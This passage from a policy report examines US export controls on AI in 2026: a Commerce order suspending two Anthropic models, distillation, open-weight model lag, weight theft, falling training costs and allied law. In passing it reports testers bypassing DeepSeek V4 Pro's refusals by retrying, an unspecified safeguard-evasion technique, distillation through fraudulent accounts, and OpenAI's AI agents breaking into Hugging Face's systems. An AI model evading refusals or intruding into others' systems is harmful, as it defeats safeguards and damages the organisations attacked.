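The EAR let BIS control technology and software, so Rozenshtein considers a control on model weights the easiest to justify. But Fable 5's customers never received the weights. The government therefore needed to show that they received something else that counts as an export.

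One theory is that the model's answers are the controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, so instructions for building a controlled cyberweapon might qualify. Rozenshtein thinks the regulations arguably cover such answers. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help produce. The theory also does little to justify blocking harmless uses, such as getting help with a cover letter.

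The other candidate is access itself, but the deemed-export rule applies only if a company "releases" technology to a foreign person. BIS said in 2016 that merely being able to access technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or source code. The rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

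Harvard Law Review expects the government to point to distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, did this to its models. This is the government's best argument, because distillation transfers part of what makes a model valuable. But distillation takes many answers, so the argument would support limits on mass collection better than a license requirement for a single question.

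BIS's own record also counts against the order. Its advisory opinions had treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR, and Mayer Brown notes that they were still on the bureau's website. WilmerHale notes that the bureau also supported the Remote Access Security Act. The November rule on remote access does not rely on the June letter's theory, because it regulates chips, not queries to a model.

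No court has ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic, which had recently filed for a stock market listing, negotiated instead of suing. The government can therefore use the same legal theory again.

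### Foreign employees in American offices

If a Canadian engineer worked for Anthropic in San Francisco on a temporary visa, letting her use Mythos 5 counted as an export to Canada under the order. A Brazilian colleague with a green card could keep using it, because the EAR do not treat permanent residents as foreign persons.

Entry 4E091 had exempted permanent employees from its deemed-export requirement, but the June letter had no such exemption for its first two weeks. Rozenshtein warned that excluding foreign staff could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A lasting restriction could also make it hard for American laboratories to hire from abroad.

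Anthropic's customers had similar problems. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for internal tools that sent requests to the models automatically. If a bank in Chicago had built Fable 5 into its programming software, an Indian contractor could have triggered a deemed export without knowing which model the software used.

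The 26 June letter based access on a list of employers instead of nationality. A German engineer at an approved bank could use Mythos 5, but would lose access if she moved to a startup that was not on the list. This was easier to administer because Anthropic only had to know which organization held the account. The letter also let Lutnick choose the organizations and change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

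Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If it can separate foreign users from Americans, a similar order would do less damage in the United States, and officials might be more willing to issue one.

### A fast order without published criteria

BIS had used is-informed letters before, mostly for chips and chipmaking equipment. In April 2025 it used one to require licenses for Nvidia's sales of H20 chips to China, which led Nvidia to take a $5.5 billion charge. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the use of such a letter as ordinary but the breadth of the June 2026 order as unprecedented. The chip letters usually covered sales to particular countries or companies.

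This method gives companies little time to prepare. Anthropic had an hour and a half, compared with the four months companies had before the Diffusion Rule's control on weights. National Law Review argues that restrictions imposed this way take effect instantly but are lifted slowly or through litigation. The Anthropic order only partly fits that claim, because the government lifted it after 18 days without a court ruling.

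R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments that inspectors can count. This is a strong objection to controlling files that anyone can copy, but a weaker one to controlling hosted models, because every user depends on servers that the developer can shut off. Blocking only some users was difficult, but Anthropic made both models unavailable worldwide within hours, which no government could do with an open-weight model.

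The government has not published the test it applied, and nothing about the order appeared in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules. Hoefer describes two tests it might have used. Officials could ask whether a model lets an adversary do more than existing models allow, or they could restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if existing models have the same ability. Waiting to prove that a model adds something new may mean acting too late, but restricting every model with a sensitive ability would cover nearly all advanced models.

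Neither test explains the order well on the public evidence. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Under the test of added ability, the report alone would not have justified restricting Fable 5. Under the broader test, the government should have restricted the other models too, and Rozenshtein cites reports that it had no plans to. Officials may have feared that people would find a way to unlock everything Mythos 5 could do, which would distinguish it from the weaker models. But they have not shown that anyone had done so.

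Anthropic has proposed its own criteria, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The criteria would rate a technique for evading safeguards by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still take, and how easily others could discover the technique. These criteria are sensible, but developers have an interest in scoring their own models' weaknesses as minor, so a government that wanted to rely on the scores would need its own testers.

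### Whether the order reduced the risk

The order led Anthropic to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reports that it blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI found the old safeguards that strong, the improvement was probably small.

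The fix, a new classifier, blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The shutdown also took the models away from people using them to find and repair flaws. Axios reports that the loss weakened allies' cyber defenses. Hoefer mentions a letter from cybersecurity experts who wanted the government to reverse the order. An attacker who had relied on Fable 5 for the tasks in Amazon's report could have switched to another model Anthropic tested.

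If a Chinese group had been using Mythos 5, cutting off its access was more valuable. The group would have kept the answers it had already collected, but it could not have collected more or run attacks with the model. The government could have got most of that benefit without taking Fable 5 from the public, either by suspending the suspected accounts or by requiring approval of Mythos partners, as it did from 26 June.

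### The voluntary review set up ten days earlier

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. He had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a framework for reviewing models before release. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber abilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can also choose to select those partners with officials.

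The executive order states that its section on reviews does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on two new Anthropic models. The requirement is legally compatible with the order because the department relied on a separate statute, but developers can hardly treat the review as optional if officials who dislike a release may respond by requiring a license. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

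Early access might not have prevented the dispute either. In the weeks before launch, Anthropic had worked with the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute to test Fable 5's safeguards, but Amazon's researchers still found something that alarmed officials. Anthropic has since promised the American government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious weaknesses, and computing power for joint research.

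OpenAI cooperated before it received any known order. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step, and Axios reports that the company considered the government reviews unsustainable. According to National Law Review, OpenAI also reportedly gave the government the right to approve certain customers. There is no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI with an export order, but it made these concessions while Fable 5 was still switched off.

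No second letter restricting access to a model seems to have become public by early December. This is only weak evidence that BIS has not sent one, because BIS does not publish such letters and a recipient may prefer to stay quiet. In his 26 June letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the requirements if circumstances changed. Even after the order ended, therefore, foreign users' access still depended on the US government, a dependence that President Macron of France criticized at the G7 summit.

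Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could control models more predictably by listing them temporarily under 0Y521, a holding category on the control list for items not yet classified, and publishing the technical features that put a model there. Developers could then check whether a model is covered before releasing it. A listing would still leave open whether using a model to answer a foreigner's question is an export. Congress could settle that by deciding whether BIS may control remote access to models as well as to chips.

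## How capabilities spread without a controlled export

A rival can gain an AI model's abilities without anyone applying for an export license. The June order kept foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, but it did not affect similar abilities in models that other companies had already published. A rival can also train its own model on answers it buys, steal the weights, or wait until better methods make a similar model cheap to train.

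### Open-weight releases

The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor its users, ban them or withdraw the model. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can reverse that training, and users can often get past the refusals without doing so. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused the institute's hacking tasks, but that testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

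From January to late May 2026, the best open models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single score. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open model available and calculated how long ago the leading closed model had last scored no higher.

AISI and the Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, compare individual models instead. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from the Beijing company Z.ai that was probably the strongest open model in June. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October result for a newer version, GLM-5.3.

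| Tester | Abilities | Open model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | Varies by date | 4 months |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
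| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | Varies by date | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the difference comes from what counts as catching up. Epoch AI treats an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model has to score higher outright, the average lag rises from four months to six. The size of the gap suggests a similar figure. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, and Epoch AI finds that the leading score rises by 14 points a year:

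8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

The measured gap also depends on which tests are used. CAISI includes some tests that it has not published, so developers cannot train for them. On one, in which a model must rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a public set of competition math problems, they scored 97% and 100%. The tests DeepSeek chose put its model about two months behind the American ones. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate of the gap may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests and laboratories do not always release their best closed models.

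CAISI's trend lines compare Chinese models with American ones, not open models with closed ones. They show the gap between the two countries widening, while an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis shows it fairly steady, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI is part of a government that would like its chip controls to look effective, but it committed to its tests before it saw DeepSeek V4 Pro's results, and AISI's short cyber tasks gave the same result for GLM-5.2.

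These lags limit how long a control on weights can delay the spread of capabilities. On 16 June 2026, Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which has similar cyber abilities to Claude Opus 4.6 by CAISI's measure. If BIS had required a license for the weights of Opus 4.6 from its release on 5 February, and nobody had stolen them, the control would have kept those abilities out of foreign hands for at most 131 days. The delay would have been longer for long attacks on a whole network, where GLM-5.2 was still behind Opus 4.6.

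A control on Anthropic's Mythos Preview would also have lasted longer, because that model was a larger jump in capability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test, three months later, of the strongest open-weight challenger, Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Given 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code to exploit, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the most capable models did so in 20 cases on average. Kimi K3 did complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights.

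American export controls barely restrict open-weight releases. The EAR generally exclude published technology, and the United States has little power to stop a Chinese company from publishing its own work. Chinese developers make most of the leading open models. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* summarizes a Stanford analysis of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025 and American developers for 15.8%. In September 2025, 63% of newly fine-tuned models on the site were based on Chinese models. Chip controls affect Chinese developers only by limiting what they can train.

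The White House's voluntary review of new models reportedly does not cover open-weight models either, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

States, companies and small groups can all download the same file, but they can't all run it on the same scale. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of fast memory, enough to hold a trillion weights at one byte each. At $3 per chip-hour, renting it costs $24 an hour, which a small group can afford. Someone willing to wait may need only a single graphics card, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer cards match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

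### Distillation through paid access

In distillation, a "student" model learns from answers supplied by a "teacher" model. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. The company training the student needs only an account that gives it access to the teacher, not the teacher's weights.

American laboratories made detailed accusations of distillation in February 2026. In *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within a day.

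That month, OpenAI told a House committee that people linked to DeepSeek had hidden their identities to get around OpenAI's access limits. Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make its Gemini models reveal their reasoning, but did not name a company.

Anthropic based its accusations on IP addresses, account data and information from other companies. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence, and the three companies did not immediately answer reporters' questions about it. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. DeepSeek addressed an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when it published a paper on its R1 model in *Nature*. The company said it had not deliberately trained the underlying model on answers from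 OpenAI's models, but that web pages it collected contained some of those answers.

The volumes sound large, but copying on this scale is cheap. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, 16 million of them would come to 32 billion tokens. At $25 per million tokens, the bill would be $800,000. Training a model with 37 billion active parameters on those tokens would take

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 32 × 10^9 ≈ 7.1 × 10^21 FLOP

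or less than seven hours on the 757 H100s that a foreign data center can rent to restricted companies without a license. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation still requires advanced chips, so chip controls limit it. That is true of training a strong student model in the first place, which takes hundreds of times as much computation, but not of this last step.

How much ability a student model picks up depends heavily on the task. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a model much smaller than R1, with 32 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples, most of them showing R1's full reasoning. On a difficult high-school math competition, the student scored 72.6% and R1 scored 79.8%. The same small model reached only 47% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning and no teacher.

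Even a tiny number of answers from one model can help improve another. In *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter open model on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The model then solved 17 of 30 competition problems, up from 8, partly because the researchers also made it reason for longer. A small group could afford this, although most of the skill must already have been in the open model.

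Distillation has worked less well in other cases. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters found the models' answers about as good as ChatGPT's, but tests showed that the models had mainly copied its style and improved little on tasks that the training examples did not cover. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 is weak at exploiting software flaws, since American companies block many requests for exploits and so leave fewer such answers to copy. But Moonshot may also have spent less effort on this skill, so the test result alone does not show what caused the weakness.

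No entry on the control list covers a model's ordinary answers. The June order would have stopped distillation of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only because it stopped nearly all use of them. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He promised to share information with the laboratories and to explore ways to hold those responsible accountable. China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusation.

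For now, the laboratories mostly defend their models themselves, by looking for suspicious accounts and hiding the models' detailed reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic described stronger defenses in October, and cites a report in *The Information* that DeepSeek is struggling with such measures. It estimates that losing access to American models' answers could help widen the Chinese lag, now three to six months, to about nine months. That forecast is based on news reports and also assumes that Chinese companies will lose access to rented chips.

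### Theft of weights

A license requirement works on companies that want to stay in business. Someone who breaks into a laboratory to steal model weights already risks prison for computer crime and theft of trade secrets, so the added penalty for exporting without a license makes little difference. A foreign intelligence officer may be out of reach of American courts. An export control can help against theft only indirectly, by requiring companies that lawfully hold the weights to protect them, as entry 4E091 would have done for copies abroad.

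Theft can also be quick. A connection of one gigabit per second can carry one terabyte of weights in a little over two hours.

Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues describe what protecting weights would require in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organization RAND. They identify 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to tampering with hardware, and propose five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

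| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hacker | One person, weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency, ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Leading state agency, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion |

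At SL3, a laboratory keeps its weights on a few closely monitored systems, sharply limits who can read the weights, and runs a program to detect disloyal employees. The higher levels add much stricter isolation and physical limits on how fast data can leave. RAND expected SL5 to need new security research and help from government agencies.

Judging by their public statements, laboratories are well below that. In May 2025, Anthropic added security measures that included limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve certain access. It said the measures should protect its most capable model from most criminal groups and other non-state attackers, but did not claim they could stop the most sophisticated state attackers or insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended SL2 for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks and SL4 for models that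 could fully automate AI research. These recommendations do not show that Google had reached either level.

Several known leaks involved people with legitimate access. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted them online. The French company Mistral said in January 2024 that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied files about Google's AI chips and data centers into a notes program on his work laptop, then uploaded them to a personal account. Those files did not include model weights, but an insider could copy weights too if the laboratory did not limit access and outgoing data.

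Nobody knows how many thefts of model weights have gone undetected. States are the most likely to be able to steal from a well-protected laboratory, and they have the chips to use what they take. An ordinary company would risk lawsuits and sanctions if it sold a stolen model. A small group would struggle to steal one from a leading laboratory, but could use any copy that leaked.

A stolen model also loses value as open models catch up. Estimates suggest that models with the same abilities will be free to download in roughly four to eight months, or somewhat later after a jump like Mythos Preview. Having those abilities early may still be worth a great deal to an intelligence service.

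### Falling training costs

Even if nobody copies a model, other developers will eventually learn to train an equally good one with less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, a roughly threefold reduction each year. Its plausible range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly reduction of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about fourfold a year.

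Based on recent models, the training compute needed for a given capability could be falling faster. According to Epoch AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took about 3.3 × 10^25 operations to train. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out nine months later and scored higher with 4.2 × 10^24, about an eighth as many. But the two companies had different aims, the Claude figure is an estimate, and DeepSeek may have trained on answers from other companies' models. A sixfold fall per year is therefore a reasonable fast case, though not an established rate.

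If the computation needed falls by a factor of g each year, the time until it has fallen by a factor of k is

time in years = ln k / ln g

Suppose a government sets a threshold of 10^26 training operations because it considers models trained with that much compute dangerous. The table shows how long it takes before developers can train an equally capable model with compute well below the threshold.

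| Operations needed for the same model | At 3 times a year | At 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25, half the threshold | 7.6 months | 4.6 months |
| 1 × 10^25, a tenth | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 3 × 10^24, a four-month run on 757 H100s | 3.2 years | 2.0 years |

By the last row, a company could train the model on chips rented from a single foreign data center without reaching the limit in the remote access rule. At $2 per chip-hour, the cost of the final training run would have fallen from about $140 million to $4 million.

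These times probably understate the difficulty for newcomers. The cost excludes salaries, data and failed experiments. Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues also found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that many efficiency gains appear mainly at large scale, so a developer with few chips benefits less than the average suggests. The main users of this route are therefore well-funded companies and states. Small groups can instead download models that others have trained.

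The same trend appears at a roughly fixed amount of computation. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 on Epoch AI's index in December 2024. A year later, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146 with only about a quarter more training computation, a gain equal to nearly a year's progress at the frontier.

A government could lower its threshold by two-thirds every year to keep covering the same abilities. But each reduction would bring more developers under the rules, and the government would soon be regulating universities and ordinary companies.

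Export controls do little to stop AI development methods from spreading. Researchers publish many of them, which generally takes them outside the US Export Administration Regulations. Unpublished methods can count as controlled technology, but employees remember them when they change jobs. Chip controls still have some effect because developers need computing power for the experiments that lead to better methods.

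### What a few months of delay are worth

Supporters of controls can accept this and still argue that delay is useful. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

How much this helps depends on how fast defenders act. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. The model, which trailed the frontier by half a year, worked backwards from the fixes in the browser's public code to the flaws. It produced attacks for six releases at about $1,000 each. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, but a hospital with old equipment may take months to install any update.

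Defenders use open models too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI considers this overstated, because attackers can change their methods within a week and many of their targets can't adapt that quickly.

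Limits on chips also restrict how many copies of a model someone can run. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated network attack. Running a model like DeepSeek-V3, 757 H100s could generate an estimated one million tokens per second, enough for 1,000 such attempts in about 28 hours. A million attempts would take more than three years. A limit of that size would therefore slow a campaign against every company in a country, but do little to protect the first thousand targets.

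Those first attempts are cheap. AISI estimates that one cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro did not get as far into the network.

The evidence that chip limits cause delay in competition between states is suggestive but recent. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. In late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best American model 65. Artificial Analysis had just changed its method in a way that lowered Chinese models' relative scores, so the new rules on renting cannot account for the whole gap.

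A lead in test scores may also matter less than who uses the models. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America, which has bet on frontier models, could be losing ground to cheaper open ones. A bank that wants to summarize documents may not care that a model is six months old if it costs half as much. An army or an AI laboratory has more reason to care, especially if better models speed up research on the next ones, as several American and Chinese developers say theirs already do.

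The months of delay help cyber defense only if defenders can use the closed models during that time. Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone for more than two weeks in June, while anyone could download GLM-5.2.

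## What allied governments could adopt in their own law

American limits on rented chips already apply in allied countries such as the Netherlands and Japan, because they cover the hardware wherever it is. Allied governments could still add a lot with their own rules. Their police can search local data centers, their courts can order those data centers to hand over customer records, and their laws can reach some models and chips that are outside US jurisdiction. Most of these governments could probably control model weights by adding an entry to their export control lists, but requiring licenses for ordinary chip rentals would usually take new legislation.

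### A Dutch rental under European law

Suppose a Dutch data center rents 5,000 H200s to an internet company in Shenzhen that is building a chatbot. The European Union's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021, which applies directly in the Netherlands, gives officials several grounds for demanding a license, but none covers this deal.

Under the regulation, sending software or technology out of the EU electronically is an export. The data center sends only the results of the customer's own work, much like the American providers that BIS advised in 2009. If the customer downloads the weights of a model it has trained, a valuable file leaves the EU, but the EU's 2025 control list has no entry for weights.

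The controls on technical assistance look more promising because the regulation's definition includes "any other technical service", which could cover operating a cluster for someone. But a provider needs a license only for help connected with listed items, and only if it knows, or officials have told it, that the items are for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. The controls on brokering have the same limit. They also apply only to deals that supply goods from one non-EU country to another, so they don't cover an agent who introduces a tenant to a data center.

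Catch-all controls restrict unlisted items based on their end use. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a 2025 survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that allies confine these controls almost entirely to weapons of mass destruction and military uses. In the EU, the military controls require a formal arms embargo, and the EU's embargo on China is a 1989 political declaration that does not clearly qualify. Even if it did, the military controls would not cover a commercial chatbot.

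The EU can forbid cloud rentals of AI chips through sanctions. In October 2025 it banned certain AI and high-performance computing services for Russia. But all 27 governments must agree to sanctions, and they are unlikely to do so for China's largest internet companies.

The Netherlands would therefore need a new law to license rentals case by case. It could control model weights sooner, because Article 9 of the regulation lets a member state list additional items for reasons of public security. The Dutch government used this power in 2023 for chipmaking machines. EU law defines software as programs and technology as information needed to develop, produce or use goods. Weights are files of numbers and may fit neither definition, so the government would have to list them explicitly.

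A national list is also easy to get around inside the single market. A Dutch company could send the weights to Ireland without a license, and an Irish company could then export them unless Irish officials intervened. Article 10 allows those officials to apply the Dutch list, but only after telling the exporter that the item may threaten public security.

An EU-wide entry would work better. In November 2025 the EU added items to its common list under a new "500" series, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. However, member states still issue licenses and prosecute violations.

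### Which AI chips the allies list

All the main partners already control some AI servers under an old Wassenaar Arrangement entry for powerful computers, which Taiwan copies without being a member. The entry covers computers above 70 "weighted teraflops". This measure takes the speed of calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions of operations per second, and multiplies it by 0.3 or 0.9 depending on the type of processor. Calculations this precise matter for physics simulations but very little for AI.

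Eight H100s in a server perform about 272 trillion such operations per second. Even with the lower weight, that gives

272 × 0.3 ≈ 82

so the server probably needs a license to leave the EU or Japan. Eight of Nvidia's newer B300s manage only about 10 trillion, because Nvidia gave up most of their 64-bit speed in favor of AI calculations. With the higher weight, that gives

10 × 0.9 = 9

The entry therefore covers the older server but not the newer one, which is several times better at training AI models.

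Newer entries may fill part of this gap. Cooley's *EU Issues 2025 Update to Dual-Use Control List* (2025) describes wider controls on high-performance chips and gives field programmable logic devices (chips whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure) as the example, but does not make clear whether the EU now covers Nvidia's processors. In early 2025, Japan announced controls on advanced processors that could guide missiles. According to Tom's Hardware's *Japan tightens chipmaking export controls amid US-China tech tensions*, it was also unclear whether these controls covered Nvidia's chips.

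CSIS concludes that these governments all have the power to add AI chips to their export control lists. Their differences with Washington therefore come partly from a lack of will or of staff to enforce the rules.

### Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Britain may be able to act fastest. Its Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers control technical assistance by order, and defines such assistance as services that can be used to develop, produce or use goods or technology. Rented computing arguably fits that definition, although a court might disagree. In 2022 Britain also put China under its military end-use controls, so officials can require an exporter to get a license for an unlisted item going to the Chinese armed forces or police.

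Japan's main export law, from 1949, covers transfers of technology as well as goods. Japan also keeps a list of foreign organizations that need extra scrutiny, including about 110 in China by early 2025. But CSIS notes that the list covers only organizations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, so it would not normally include a company like Tencent.

British and Japanese officials have published advice on cloud services for people who store or share controlled documents. Britain looks at where the sender and the intended recipient are, regardless of where the server is. Japan generally does not require a license for storing one's own technology on a foreign server. The advice gives little help with a customer who rents thousands of processors.

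South Korea has a separate law to protect industrial technology, and CSIS says the country has used it repeatedly to stop companies from transferring know-how to China. The law could probably protect a Korean model's weights if the government designated them. Taiwan restricts its companies and citizens from supporting China's chip industry, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its own trade blacklist. Neither approach clearly covers renting out computing power.

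None of these governments appears to have listed model weights. The table shows the most likely ways they could act.

| Government | Controlling weights | Licensing ordinary rentals |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | New entry on the common list | New legislation, or a ban through sanctions |
| Netherlands | National list | New legislation |
| United Kingdom | Ministerial order | Possibly a ministerial order |
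| Japan | New entry on the technology list | Probably an amended law |
| South Korea | Export list or industrial technology law | Probably new legislation |
| Taiwan | Export list | Probably new legislation |

A license requirement also needs to cover companies' foreign subsidiaries. In 2019 Japan restricted exports to South Korea of several chemicals used in chipmaking. A World Bank analysis cited by CSIS found that Japanese companies moved production to their Korean subsidiaries, which the Japanese rules did not cover. A Dutch cloud company could similarly avoid Dutch rules by serving Chinese customers from a subsidiary in another country.

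### Rules in the countries that host data centers

Malaysia has the most at stake in Southeast Asia, but its government knows little about the chips there. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports industry estimates that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. Companies do not need a license to import AI chips, and data centers do not have to say who uses them. Since July 2025, exporters have needed a permit to send American AI chips out of Malaysia or through it.

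On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centers would have to disclose who operates them, where they are and how many AI chips they bring in, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). He later limited the requirement to chips under US export controls. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the government is also collecting information about customers, and that a broader data center bill should reach parliament in 2027.

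Many operators will not be able to answer every question, because some only provide the building, power and cooling for other companies' servers, and most have promised their clients confidentiality. On 1 December Johari asked the United States for a list of Nvidia's buyers. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told parliament, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

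Singapore has better information about the chips it hosts, but most of the chips its companies buy never enter the country. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 but used only about 1% of its chips, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will let American officials inspect data centers there. American officials inspected Megaspeed in June 2025.

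In February 2025 Singapore charged three people under its own law for allegedly naming Malaysia as the final destination of servers that may have gone elsewhere (Mondaq's *The United States And Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement*). The case depends on false statements, so prosecutors do not have to show that anyone broke American law. Such charges would not work against a company that openly rents chips to a Chinese customer.

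Singaporean minister Josephine Teo said the American server maker Supermicro gave investigators very little information about Megaspeed's purchases, and that Singapore told American officials about the problem, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*.

In 2025 trade frameworks with the United States, Indonesia and Thailand promised to cooperate on export controls. Thailand has had a law on trade related to weapons of mass destruction since 2019, while Indonesia has lacked a comprehensive export control law. Neither is known to require licenses for data center rentals.

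The United Arab Emirates has negotiated the most. Its leading AI company, G42, agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested in it in 2024, and the two governments announced an AI partnership in May 2025. That November, the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, with security and reporting conditions. At the B300's 54,000 TPP each, they would have

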